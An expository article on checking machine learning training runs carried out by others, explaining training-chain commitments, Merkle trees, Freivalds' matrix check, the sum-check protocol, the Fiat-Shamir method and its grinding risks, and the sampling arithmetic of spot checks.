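# Cryptographic proofs and statistical tests for checking machine learning computation

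## The problem of checking a training run that someone else carried out

A machine learning model consists of a program and a long list of numbers, the weights, which determine what the program does with an input. Training is the computation that finds the weights. For the largest models, it takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months, so only a few organisations can do it, and everyone else depends on what those organisations report. The weights contain no readable record of how they were produced. A customer who pays for a million steps of training would receive a very similar file if the provider skipped a tenth of them.

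There are two kinds of methods for checking a training run that someone else carried out. A cryptographic proof gives a mathematical guarantee that the check will fail if even one multiplication departed from the computation's description, unless whoever made the proof solved a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible or had improbable luck. A statistical test catches a departure with a probability that depends on the departure's size and kind. Papers report both kinds of result as small error probabilities, which makes them look more alike than they are.

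Several groups want to check training runs that someone else carried out. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers organisations that hire a provider to adapt an open model to their own data and cannot see whether the provider did all the agreed work or planted a backdoor. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the customer never gets access to the weights. On regulation, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting by developers does not replace external verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from the concern that a government may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot confirm that its rivals are doing the same. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) is written for readers of research papers, who rarely have the resources to reproduce the training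 behind a claimed improvement. These checks are not yet routine. *AViD Workshop 2026* (FAR.AI, 2026), an account of a May 2026 meeting of over 100 researchers, lists evidence about training among the directions for future research, after the more tractable problem of proving which version of a model is running.

### Training as a chain of states

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the program takes a small portion of the data, called a batch, and measures how badly the current weights do on it (the loss). It then computes in which direction each weight would have to move to make the loss rise (the gradient), and moves the weight a little the other way. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write the step as

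W_i = W_{i−1} − η · ∇L(W_{i−1})

where W_i stands for the weights after step i, L for the average loss over the batch and η for the learning rate, a setting that controls how far the weights move. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight of 2.00 whose gradient is 0.5 becomes 1.95.

Most practical training rules also keep running averages of past gradients, and the next step depends on them. The full state after a step is therefore the weights θ together with this optimizer state s, and each step is a function that takes the state and a batch d and returns the next state. In the notation of Liu and Sharma, (θ_{i+1}, s_{i+1}) = f(θ_i, s_i, d_i). *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) represents a whole run as a chain C_0 → C_1 → … → C_n, from a random starting point C_0 to the finished model in C_n. The starting point, the training rule, the order of the batches and the random seeds (the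 short numbers from which a program generates its "random" choices) determine the rest of the chain, apart from small rounding differences between chips.

This chain breaks the claim that a run produced certain weights into n claims about single links, and anyone who holds C_i, the batch and the rule can check a link without the others. If two parties start from the same C_0 and report different final models, there must be a first step where their results differ. Arun and colleagues use this fact in a protocol for settling disputes, in which a referee with little computing power finds that step and repeats only one operation inside it. But if someone computes 999,999 links honestly and swaps in different weights at one more, the final model may have nothing to do with the stated run.

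Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, gives four reasons why the obvious check, repeating every step from C_0 and comparing the results, is unworkable. The developer will probably refuse to hand over data, weights and settings. Repeating every run takes as much computation as the original runs did; Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, observe that a government auditing this way would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Because of hardware noise, even an honest repetition drifts from the original. Finally, the developer may have constructed a second, false account of the training that leads to the same weights.

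Unlimited computing power would not remove that last difficulty. In the false account that takes the least computation of those Shavit mentions, someone claims that the weights are the random starting point and that no training has been done yet. That chain has no training steps for a verifier to check. The verifier therefore needs rules about which chains are acceptable, such as requiring the starting weights to come from a known random number generator and a short seed.

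### The parties and what they keep

The *prover* is the party that did the computation and wants others to believe its claim. For training, this is the model developer. The *verifier* checks the claim with much less computation than the prover used. Shavit assumes a prover that may gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear to comply. This is the right assumption because an openly defiant developer does not submit to checks, and an honest one would pass any check, weak or strong.

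Developers routinely save copies of the weights during training, called *checkpoints*, in case a machine fails. A *training transcript* is the prover's record of the run: the data and its order, the settings, the random seeds and a series of checkpoints. If the next step depends on optimizer state, the transcript has to include that too. For Adam, a common optimizer, this state takes up twice as much space as the weights. A *forged transcript* gives a false account of the run that produced the model. It may be entirely invented, or accurate except for one batch that the prover wants to hide.

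### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

Examining part of a transcript is worthless if the prover can edit the transcript after learning which part the verifier will examine. Cryptographic hash functions solve this problem by making such edits detectable. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value, 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same value, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two different files with the same value. Hashing takes little time compared with training. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 chip to hash the weights and optimizer state of a model with 8 billion weights.

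To make a *commitment*, the prover publishes the hash of some data. When the prover later reveals the data, the verifier hashes it again, and a match shows that the data has not changed since publication. Shavit suggests that the prover commit to settings and batches before training begins, so that it cannot tailor the data to a result it already knows. This does not extend easily to reinforcement learning, where the model's own behaviour generates the data during training. In the protocol of Su and colleagues, the provider commits to its record after training, but before a random draw selects which parts of the run the auditors will repeat.

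If the prover used one hash over a whole transcript, it would have to reveal the whole transcript to prove any part of it. A *Merkle tree* avoids this. For eight items, x1 to x8, which might be checkpoints, the prover hashes each item to get h1 to h8, then hashes neighbouring pairs to get h12, h34, h56 and h78, then pairs of those to get h1234 and h5678. Finally, it hashes these two together to get the root, which is the only value it publishes.

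Suppose the verifier now asks for x3. The prover sends x3 and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The verifier computes h3 from x3 and works upward:

- h34 from h3 and h4
- h1234 from h12 and h34
- the root from h1234 and h5678

If the result equals the published root, x3 was third in the tree when the prover published the root. A substitute for x3 would pass only if it led to the same hash as the original somewhere on the way up, and nobody knows how to find such a substitute. The verifier learns nothing about the other seven items except a few hashes. Each doubling of the number of items adds one hash to the reply, so a transcript with about a million entries needs twenty.

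Committing to a record does not make it true. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that a checkpoint's hash "authenticates the file but reveals nothing about the process that produced it". A prover can commit to a forged transcript as easily as to an honest one, and the commitment only prevents the prover from changing that transcript later without detection.

### Error rates

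A verifier can err by rejecting an honest prover or by accepting a dishonest one. Cryptographers and statisticians use different terms for these errors.

*Completeness* is the property that an honest prover is accepted. The strictest version requires this to happen with probability 1, but many practical schemes only require a probability close to 1. The *false alarm rate* is the probability that a test rejects an honest prover. Even if this rate is low for a single check, it can be much higher for an audit that combines many checks. Suppose that a run has 1,000 stretches, that rounding noise would make five of them fail an honest repetition, and that auditors draw 20 stretches and require all of them to pass. An honest prover would then fail about 9.6% of the time, according to the formula that Su and colleagues use for such an audit.

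*Soundness error* is the greatest probability that the verifier accepts a false statement, whatever strategy the prover uses within the assumed limits. Goldreich (2008) notes in *Probabilistic Proof Systems* that this error has an explicit bound and that repetition lowers it. If a cheating prover passes one round with probability at most 1/2, its probability of passing forty independent rounds is less than one in a trillion.

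*Detection power* is the probability that a test rejects when the prover has cheated in a given way and by a given amount. A test therefore has many powers, one for each way of cheating, and its soundness error is one minus the lowest of them. For example, a test might reject 99% of the time when the prover skipped a tenth of the data, but 2% of the time when the prover altered three examples. Its soundness error is then at least 98%, even though its advertised power may well be 99%.

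Choi and colleagues define their goal as cryptographers do. The verifier should, with high probability, accept the true record and reject any false one that could feasibly be computed. They acknowledge that their own tools do not meet this definition. They argue that any check that uses much less computation than the training run will almost certainly miss a dataset that differs from the reported one in only a few points, and those points may be the ones that matter. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) singles out small additions of harmful data, such as those that plant a backdoor, as an attack that this approach does not withstand.

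Some results combine features of cryptographic soundness and statistical detection power. Liu and Sharma prove what they call a soundness theorem, which bounds the probability of wrongful acceptance in terms of k, the number of false links in the chain. In statistical terms, the theorem guarantees a minimum detection power for each amount of cheating. The soundness error is the bound at k = 1.

### Four claims that sound alike

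"We trained this model as described" can mean at least four things.

Checking a training run can mean checking the whole process, from the data to the final weights. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) uses "verifiable training" in this sense, to mean that the parameters result from running the declared procedure on the committed data with the agreed settings and architecture. Stating this claim precisely requires a record of the run's details, and *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists dataset versions and sampling policy, training code, software environment, settings and seeds, type of chip, and run logs.

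The claim may also concern the training data. A publisher may want to know that its books were not used, or a customer may want to know that its records were. Showing that data was not used is much harder, because a single undeclared batch at any point in training would make the claim false. Inspecting the dataset is not enough by itself, since the developer may have trained on a different one.

A claim about the amount of computation can set a minimum or a maximum. Jia and colleagues want a prover to show that it spent *at least* the effort of training, so that a thief cannot pass off a stolen model as its own work. A treaty would more likely require a developer to show that it used *at most* a certain number of operations. Even a flawless proof about one run cannot establish this, because the developer may have continued the training on undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues therefore treat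 checking that declared computing is reported accurately and ruling out undeclared computing as separate problems.

Finally, some claims are about the model itself, for example that it scores below some threshold on a test of dangerous knowledge. A verifier with access to the weights can run that test without knowing how the model was trained. Verifying that the training was carried out correctly does not settle such a claim. *Refereed Learning* (2025) finds that the standard methods for verifying computations are ill suited to assessing a model's accuracy, even when the model's code is available.

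Of the four claims, the chain claim establishes the most about a run's history. Anyone who has verified it and can inspect the committed data also knows what went into the run and how much computation it required. Proving a claim about the data or the computation does not establish the chain claim. For example, proof that a corpus was among the training data does not show what other data was used.

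### Three questions for any method

The first step is to establish exactly which statement the method checks. It might check that the submitted chain is valid and leads to these weights, but a regulator also wants to know that this chain is the one that actually took place. Choi and colleagues distinguish faithfulness, which means that the checkpoints could have come from the stated training, from uniqueness, which means that the prover cannot find a different dataset that would have led to the same weights through honest training. A method may ensure faithfulness without ensuring uniqueness. The statement may also allow for some deviation. Su and colleagues say they aim to detect only deviations that shift the gradients by more than a threshold measured on honest runs.

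Guarantees also differ in which provers they cover. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* stresses that soundness in the classical theory covers all cheating strategies, including those that no computer could carry out. Thaler (2022), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, contrasts this with "arguments", for which convincing proofs of false statements may exist as long as finding them takes a prohibitive amount of computing power. Work on training often assumes much weaker opponents. Jia and colleagues defend only against a prover who spends less computation than honest training would take, whereas Shavit must account for one willing to spend twice as much to hide a forbidden run. Su and colleagues assume an honest majority on the auditing committee and a provider who responds to financial penalties. The fast version of Liu and Sharma's system assumes that the prover cannot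 tamper with a disguised program on the prover's own computer.

The remaining question, and the easiest to overlook, is which source of randomness the method's error probability is taken over. It may be the verifier's own random choices, such as which links to repeat, or hardware noise, which determines whether an honest repetition lands close enough to the original. It may also be a sample of past attacks, in which case "99% detected" describes only those attacks and doesn't guarantee the same rate for new ones. The formal definition by Choi and colleagues distinguishes noise in the training run, the verifier's randomness and the adversary's randomness. The verifier controls only its own randomness, which helps only while it stays secret. A prover who can predict which of a thousand links the verifier will repeat can cheat in one of the others with no chance of being caught.

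## What an all-or-nothing proof guarantees

A check has an *all-or-nothing guarantee* if its soundness error is tiny, and equally small for a minimal departure and a total fabrication. In Thaler's formal version, both parties know a function f and an input x, the prover claims that y = f(x), and the two exchange messages until the verifier accepts or rejects. The soundness error is at most δ if

Pr[the verifier accepts] ≤ δ for every x, every y ≠ f(x) and every permitted strategy of the prover.

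The probability here comes only from the verifier's random choices. The bound δ is the same for any y that differs from f(x), however small the difference. Suppose f is a training run of a million steps. The same δ applies whether the prover skipped one batch and ended up with slightly different weights or copied the weights from another model. Because the bound covers every permitted strategy, the verifier does not need a list of known tricks or an estimate of how often provers cheat.

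The proof guarantees that the output is correct for the function as written. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this problem from program verification, which checks a program against a specification of what it should do. If the training code has a bug and the prover runs it faithfully, the prover's claim is true and the verifier should accept it.

Like statistical tests, these proofs have some probability of error. Lecture notes from MIT present this small probability as part of what distinguishes interactive proofs from classical ones. Thaler points out that interaction would be pointless if the verifier insisted on a soundness error of exactly zero, because the prover could write out a whole conversation that ends in acceptance, including the verifier's side, and send that instead. This would be an ordinary written proof, and researchers believe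 that written proofs a verifier can check efficiently can establish far fewer statements than interactive ones. Cryptographic proofs differ from statistical tests in that their error bound holds for every false statement, rather than only for some kinds of cheating.

The upper limit on δ is a choice. The textbook definition requires only that δ be at most 1/3, since repeating the protocol reduces the error. Designers of practical systems aim for around 2^−128, or about 3 in 10^39.

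### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

The simplest example is a method Freivalds published in 1977 for checking the product of two matrices. Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. The small case here uses arithmetic modulo 101, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101. Because 101 is prime, we can divide by any number except 0, which makes this number system a finite field.

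Let A be the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B be the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The prover claims that the product is C, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), so the last entry is too large by 1.

The verifier does not multiply A by B. It draws two random numbers r1 and r2 between 0 and 100, puts them in a vector r, and computes Br, then A(Br), and separately Cr. If C were the true product, A(Br) and Cr would be equal for every r. Here they are

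A(Br) = (19·r1 + 22·r2, 43·r1 + 50·r2)

Cr = (19·r1 + 22·r2, 43·r1 + 51·r2)

For r = (2, 5), Br is (40, 54) and A(Br) is (148, 336), which reduces to (47, 33) modulo 101. Cr is (148, 341), which reduces to (47, 38). The second entries disagree, so the verifier rejects. In general they differ by r2, so the false claim passes only if r2 is 0, which has probability 1/101, just under 1%.

No false matrix passes with a probability above 1/101. Let D be the difference between the claimed product and the true one. At least one row of D, (d1, d2), is not all zeros, and the claim passes only if d1·r1 + d2·r2 = 0. If d2 is nonzero, then for any r1, exactly one of the 101 possible values of r2 satisfies this equation, namely −d1·r1/d2. If d1 is nonzero, the same argument works with r1 and r2 exchanged. If both rows are wrong, two equations must hold at once, and for most such matrices the probability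 drops to 1/10,201.

A prover gains nothing by keeping the lie small, because the verifier catches a 51 in place of the 50 exactly as often as it would catch a 97. However, the verifier cannot distinguish 151 from 50, because they are equal modulo 101. If the claim is about ordinary whole numbers, the modulus has to be larger than any number that could come up. Thaler notes that such overflow problems are frequent when designers use finite fields for whole-number arithmetic.

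The prover also has to hand over C, or a commitment to it, before the verifier draws r. If the prover knew in advance that r would be (2, 5), it could claim (48, 48) as the second row and pass the check, because 48·2 + 48·5 = 336, which is also what the honest row gives.

An error of 1% is too high for most purposes. The verifier can reduce it by repeating the check with fresh random vectors, and ten repetitions bring it below 1 in 10^20. Alternatively, everyone can use a larger prime. With the prime 2^61 − 1, a single check has an error of about 1 in 2.3 × 10^18.

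Freivalds' check saves more work as the matrices get larger. Multiplying two 4096 by 4096 matrices in the usual way takes 4096³ multiplications, or about 68.7 billion. The check needs three matrix-vector products of 4096² multiplications each, or about 50.3 million in total, which is fewer by a factor of about 1,365. Some methods multiply matrices with fewer operations than the usual way, but the check is faster than even the asymptotically fastest of them, which Thaler describes as impractical.

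Thaler presents a variant in which the verifier draws only one random number r and uses the vector (1, r, r², …). A wrong row of D then gives a nonzero polynomial in r of degree at most 4095, which is zero for at most 4095 values of r. The probability of accepting a wrong row is therefore at most 4095/p for a prime p. This bound is useless for p = 101, where it exceeds 1, but for p = 2^61 − 1 it is about 1.8 in 10^15.

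### The sum-check protocol

To use Freivalds' check, a verifier needs all three matrices. A training step contains a long series of products, each of which takes earlier results as input, so the verifier would have to receive every intermediate matrix, which is an enormous amount of data. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced the sum-check protocol in the early 1990s. It avoids this problem by letting a verifier check the total of a vast number of terms without seeing the terms. Jauregui and Miyamoto (2026), in *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck*, credit it with showing that interactive proofs are far more powerful than researchers had believed.

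The terms have to be values of a polynomial g in v variables, and the sum covers all 2^v ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. In Thaler's example, g(X1, X2, X3) = 2·X1³ + X1·X3 + X2·X3, and its values at all eight settings add up to 12. The example works unchanged modulo 101.

The protocol fixes one variable per round. In the first round, the prover adds up g over the 0/1 settings of X2 and X3 but leaves X1 open, which gives a polynomial in one variable, 8X³ + 2X + 1. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 1 and 11, and confirms that they add up to 12. To test whether this is the right polynomial, it then draws a random number, say 2, and computes the value there, 69. The prover's original claim that the eight terms add up to 12 is now replaced by the claim that the four terms with X1 = 2 add up to 69.

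The second round works the same way. The prover sends 34 + X, and the verifier confirms that 34 + 35 = 69 and draws 3. The new claim is that g(2, 3, 0) + g(2, 3, 1) = 37. In the third round the prover sends 16 + 5X, and the verifier confirms that 16 + 21 = 37, draws 6 and gets 46. No sum is left, so the verifier evaluates g(2, 3, 6) itself, finds 46 and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 13. The honest first polynomial would give it away at once, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 12. The prover has to send a different one, such as 8X³ + 3X + 1, and from then on it has a false value to defend in each round:

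| Round | True polynomial | Polynomial the prover sends | Random number | True value there | Value the prover must defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8X³ + 2X + 1 | 8X³ + 3X + 1 | 2 | 69 | 71 |
| 2 | 34 + X | 34 + 3X | 3 | 37 | 43 |
| 3 | 16 + 5X | 16 + 11X | 6 | 46 | 82 |

Every polynomial in the third column passes the verifier's addition check. But at the end the verifier computes g(2, 3, 6) = 46 and rejects because this doesn't equal 82.

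The prover's only hope is that in some round its false polynomial and the true one have the same value at the verifier's random number. From that point on its claim would be true, and it could finish the protocol honestly. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, since their difference has at most d zeros. If the field has |F| elements, the chance of such an escape is at most d/|F| per round, and over all v rounds at most

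v · d / |F|

that is, the number of variables times the degree, divided by the size of the field. In the example this is 3 · 3/101, or about 9%. Adding up the degree of each variable separately (3, 1 and 1) gives a better bound of 5/101. The particular strategy in the table does worse than that for the prover, as it succeeds only if one of the three random numbers is 0, which happens a little under 3% of the time.

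A field of 101 elements is only for illustration. Thaler puts the usual size between 2^128 and 2^256. For a sum of 2^36 terms, about as many as there are multiplications in the 4096 by 4096 product, and a polynomial g of degree 2 in each variable, sum-check takes 36 rounds and the prover sends 108 numbers. In a field of 2^128 elements, the soundness error is at most 72/2^128, or about 2 in 10^37. The prover's work is still proportional to the 2^36 terms. The verifier does a few hundred operations and evaluates g once at a random point, which can take a lot of computation if g depends on a lot of data.

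Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, proved this error bound in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every logical step of a mathematical argument. They showed that the bound holds for all provers and that the verifier never rejects an honest one. They did this partly because designers of other proof systems had published faulty security analyses.

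### Why a single error cannot stay local

If a table has a million entries and one of them is wrong, a verifier that reads one entry at random finds the mistake with probability one in a million. Freivalds' check and sum-check do far better because the verifier checks a random point of an encoding of the table, instead of the raw entries, and one wrong entry changes the encoding's value at nearly every point.

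Thaler shows this with two short lists, (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0), in arithmetic modulo 11. They differ in one place out of three. If one reads the numbers as coefficients, the lists become the polynomials 2 + x + x² and 2 + x. The encoding of each list consists of its polynomial's values at all eleven points from 0 to 10:

- 2, 4, 8, 3, 0, 10, 0, 3, 8, 4, 2 for the first list
- 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 0, 1 for the second

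The encodings disagree at every position except the first, so checking one random position finds the difference with probability 10/11. For lists of length n modulo a prime p, the encodings of any two different lists disagree in at least a fraction 1 − (n−1)/p of the positions. With a million entries and a prime near 2^61, they disagree at all but about 4 in 10^13 positions. The verifier only needs the encoding's value at the one position it draws, so nobody has to write out the whole encoding.

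The same idea turns a large matrix product into a case for sum-check. Twelve binary digits are enough to number the 4096 rows of a matrix, and twelve more number its columns, so a matrix is a function of 24 bits. Exactly one polynomial in 24 variables, with degree at most 1 in each, has the matrix entries as its values when all the variables are 0 or 1. Call these polynomials P_A, P_B and P_C. If C really is the product of A and B, then for all x and y, including values other than 0 and 1,

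P_C(x, y) = the sum of P_A(x, b) · P_B(b, y) over all 4096 settings b of twelve bits.

The verifier picks x and y at random from the field. If even one of the 16.8 million entries of C is wrong, the two sides are equal with probability at most 24/|F|. This follows from the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, which extends the counting of zeros to polynomials in several variables. The right-hand side is a sum over twelve variables with degree 2 in each, so sum-check can verify it with an additional chance of error of at most 24/|F|. In a field of 2^128 elements, the two bounds add up to about 1.4 in 10^37. These steps reduce the claim about 16.8 million entries to a claim about one value each of P_A, P_B and P_C. If A and B are the results of earlier steps, the prover and verifier can check those values with further rounds of sum-check, back to the original inputs.

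Probabilistically checkable proofs carry the same principle further, to encodings of which the verifier reads only a handful of places.

All of this relies on exact arithmetic. An encoding magnifies a discrepancy in the last decimal place as much as a fabricated result. This is a problem for training, where honest computations contain rounding errors. Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues adapt the protocol to approximate numbers in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, but the soundness error then depends on the size of the prover's initial error.

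### Proofs, arguments and the word "statistical"

The error bound for sum-check comes from counting the zeros of polynomials. It holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, because computation cannot change how many zeros a polynomial has or reveal a random number that the verifier has not drawn yet. This makes sum-check a *proof* in Thaler's strict sense, whereas an *argument* is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Outside technical definitions, people call both proofs, and most of the cryptographic proofs built for machine learning are arguments in Thaler's sense.

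The reason is the last step of sum-check, where the verifier evaluates g at a random point. The verifier can't do this if g depends on secret weights or on terabytes of training data. The usual solution is a polynomial commitment, in which the prover commits to the polynomial at the start. After the verifier draws its random point, the prover reveals the value there, with a short proof that the committed polynomial takes that value at that point.

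A commitment is much shorter than the data it stands for, so many sets of data share the same commitment. A prover with unlimited computing power could find two sets with the same commitment, wait for the verifier's random point, and open whichever set passes the check. The system's security therefore depends on nobody being able to find such a pair.

The formal name for this is a *hardness assumption*, a claim that no feasible computation solves a certain problem. One such problem is finding two inputs with the same hash. For SHA-256, the best known general method would need around 2^128 evaluations. Another is the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find the exponent x given a number h and its power h^x in a suitable number system. Cryptographers have no mathematical proof of these assumptions, but believe them because many capable people have tried to solve the problems and failed.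 A large enough quantum computer would solve the discrete logarithm problem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of cryptography and machine learning, therefore states that a prover can forge a certificate of correct computation only with negligibly small probability "under standard cryptographic assumptions".

An argument still gives an all-or-nothing guarantee. If its cryptographic assumption holds, the prover is no more likely to have one false multiplication accepted than an entirely invented model. If the assumption fails, the prover may be able to have both accepted. This risk differs from that of a test that misses small departures, because cheating less does not improve the prover's chances against an argument.

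Arguments give a weaker guarantee than proofs that hold against unlimited provers, but they can have properties that those proofs can't. Thaler mentions systems that anyone can verify, not only the party who exchanged messages with the prover. Commitments also make it easier to build a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, such as weights or data.

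Cryptographers call soundness against unlimited provers *statistical soundness*, and they call the weaker kind, which depends on hardness assumptions, *computational soundness*. The first name is unfortunate because in everyday usage a statistical result is one inferred from a sample, and it's usually weaker than a proof. A reader who sees "statistically sound protocol" in a paper about verifying training could easily mistake the protocol for a sampling test. Such a protocol catches every departure with the same near-certainty and needs no hardness assumption.

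The word "statistical" has another meaning in *statistical zero-knowledge*, which Jauregui and Miyamoto prove for their version of sum-check. It means that someone without access to the prover could have produced almost exactly the same distribution of messages, so the verifier learns practically nothing except that the statement is true. This property doesn't affect whether a cheating prover gets caught. In "statistical test", the word has its everyday meaning.

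### Removing the conversation

Sum-check requires a verifier who is present and draws random numbers. A developer who wants to convince a regulator, a customer and the public would therefore have to run the protocol separately with each of them. A recording of one run would not convince the others, because the developer and the verifier could have agreed on the "random" numbers beforehand.

The *Fiat–Shamir method*, which dates from 1986, replaces the verifier's random numbers with the output of a hash function. In the sum-check example, the prover writes down the statement and its first polynomial, hashes them, and reduces the result to a number in the field, which replaces the verifier's first random number. The prover then works out its second polynomial, hashes everything so far, and continues this way to the end. This produces a single file that anyone can check later by recomputing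 the hashes and running the verifier's checks. The method works only if the verifier's messages are plain random numbers, as they are in sum-check.

The prover can't choose a convenient random number and then fit a polynomial to it, because any change to the polynomial changes the hash and therefore the random number. It has to choose the polynomial first, as it would with a live verifier. The hashed text must also include the statement being proved, or the prover could choose the statement last. Thaler reports that several deployed systems made the mistake of leaving it out.

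However, the prover can now try again in private. If a hash leads to an unlucky number, the prover can change something in its message and hash again. Cryptographers call this grinding. A few dozen attempts would be enough against the toy version of sum-check modulo 101.

Thaler considers a more realistic protocol, with a soundness error of 2^−60. With a live verifier, a prover who made 2^30 attempts, about a billion, would have less than one chance in a billion of succeeding. At one attempt per second this would take over 30 years, and no verifier would allow it. After the Fiat–Shamir transformation, the same prover could succeed with about 2^60 hash evaluations, without contacting the verifier. In 2020, researchers paid about $45,000 for nearly 2^64 evaluations of SHA-1, an older hash function. Thaler therefore advises a soundness error well below 2^−80 for any protocol that will be made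 non-interactive, and cites a general recommendation of 100 to 128 bits of security, meaning that the fastest attack should take 2^100 to 2^128 steps.

With a live verifier, the error probability is the chance that one attempt to cheat succeeds, but without one, it determines how much computation a prover must expect to do before some attempt succeeds. A developer with enough computing power to train a large model can also evaluate a great many hashes.

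Grinding also undermines some uses of repetition. Suppose a cheating prover passes a protocol half the time. A live verifier who runs the protocol forty times in a row will almost certainly catch it. If hashes replace the live verifier, the prover can vary its message in the first run until the hash is favourable, which takes two attempts on average, and then do the same for each later run. It passes all forty after about eighty attempts. To rule this out, cryptographers require *round-by-round soundness*. Roughly, this means that once the conversation reaches a state in which the prover is bound to fail, the prover has only a negligible chance of escaping that state, whatever it sends next. Thaler reports that sum-check has this property.

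### What Fiat–Shamir assumes about the hash function

The security theorems for the Fiat–Shamir method treat the hash function as a *random oracle*, an imaginary device that returns a fresh random value for each new input and the same value whenever that input is repeated. Under this assumption, the prover can do little better than grinding. For a three-message protocol, Thaler shows that a prover who queries the oracle T times succeeds with probability at most about T times the original soundness error.

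No real hash function is a random oracle. SHA-256, for example, is a short public program that anyone can run, study or build into another program. In *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, Arnon and Yogev (2025) write that when developers replace the oracle with a real hash function, security is "merely assumed to carry over".

Garvía Bosshard and colleagues count sum-check, on its own, among the few interactive proofs that can be made non-interactive without relying on the random oracle. Thaler explains that cryptographers have constructed special families of hash functions for which, under standard hardness assumptions, it is infeasible to find an input whose hash would let a false claim pass. But practical systems generally combine a protocol such as sum-check with commitments and an ordinary hash function, and the security theorem for that combination usually relies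 on the random oracle.

In January 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed in *How to Prove False Statements* that a standard system of this type can fail. Earlier counterexamples used protocols that cryptographers had designed to be broken. This one uses a widely studied protocol with a security proof in the random oracle model. The attack works because a real hash function is a program, so the prover can choose a computation that includes it and works out in advance which "random" numbers the proof will use. The prover can then produce a valid-looking proof of a false result for that computation. They also show that for any program, someone can write another that computes the same function but allows a false proof.

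Cryptographers disagree about how much this matters. Matthew Green, in *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), takes it as a warning that idealised models can make people confident in schemes that are insecure in the real world. In *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)*, he treats it as an open question whether the guarantees still hold when a real hash function replaces the random oracle. Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the paper exciting in theory but expects no practical attacks from it, because weaknesses of this sort have been known for decades and the new cases are still "highly contrived". Arnon and Yogev work on a version of the transformation that would be secure with a concrete hash function.

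Schneier's point is fair for programs that nobody wrote with an attack in mind. An ordinary training script doesn't compute the hash function of the proof system that will later verify it. When the computation being checked is training, though, the prover is the model developer, who usually writes the training code and could supply a contrived program on purpose. A verifier can reduce this risk by inspecting the code or fixing the program before the run, or avoid it altogether by drawing the random numbers live.

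## What a statistical test guarantees

Sum-check detects one false entry among millions because the verifier checks an encoding in which that entry changes nearly every position. A statistical test uses no such encoding. The verifier examines part of the record, or a summary of it, and draws a conclusion about the whole.

People call two methods "statistical", but their error rates are justified in very different ways. In a *spot check*, the verifier replays randomly chosen steps of a committed transcript. Because the verifier supplies the randomness, the probability of catching a given forgery can be proved. It holds against any prover who committed to the transcript before the steps were chosen, even one who cheats in a way nobody has thought of. In a *distributional test*, the verifier computes a number from the evidence, such as the average size of the gradients, and checks whether it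 is typical of honest runs. The randomness comes from the training, and the error rates depend on how honest and dishonest runs behaved in past experiments.

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to the same runs, using networks of at most about 500,000 weights. They proved a bound for the spot check, but claimed only "empirically calibrated guarantees, not cryptographic ones" for the distributional part.

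### The probability of catching a forgery

Call a step forged if its recorded end state does not follow from its recorded start state, batch and settings. Suppose the prover forged a fraction f of the steps. If the verifier draws one step at random, it gets an honest one with probability 1 − f. If it makes k independent draws, it gets only honest steps with probability (1 − f)^k. The probability of catching the prover is therefore

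1 − (1 − f)^k

For a run of a million steps, this gives the following numbers:

| Forged steps | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching the prover | Chance that the prover escapes 299 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (10%) | 29 | about 2 in 10^14 |
| 10,000 (1%) | 299 | 4.95% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | about 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 | 950,000 | 99.97% |

If the prover forged a fraction f of the steps, the verifier needs roughly 3/f checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one forged step. This number does not depend on the length of the run, so if the prover forged 1% of the steps, 299 checks are enough for a run of a million steps or a billion. But a fixed number of forged steps is a smaller fraction of a longer run, so the forgery is harder to find.

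The last row of the table needs a slightly different formula, because the simple one allows the verifier to draw the same step twice. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, give the exact probability for k different steps out of N, of which the prover forged m:

1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps from N. For small samples the two formulas nearly agree. With 200 steps, ten of them forged, ten checks catch the prover with probability 40.9% by the exact formula and 40.1% by the simple one. For a single forged step the exact probability is just k/N, so a 95% chance of finding one step in a million takes 950,000 checks. (With repeated draws, it would take about three million.) The verifier would save only 5% of the cost of repeating the entire run. Dallachiesa, Pitasi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)*, build this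 rate of exchange into their protocol, where a verifier who wants 95% confidence rechecks 95% of the recorded items.

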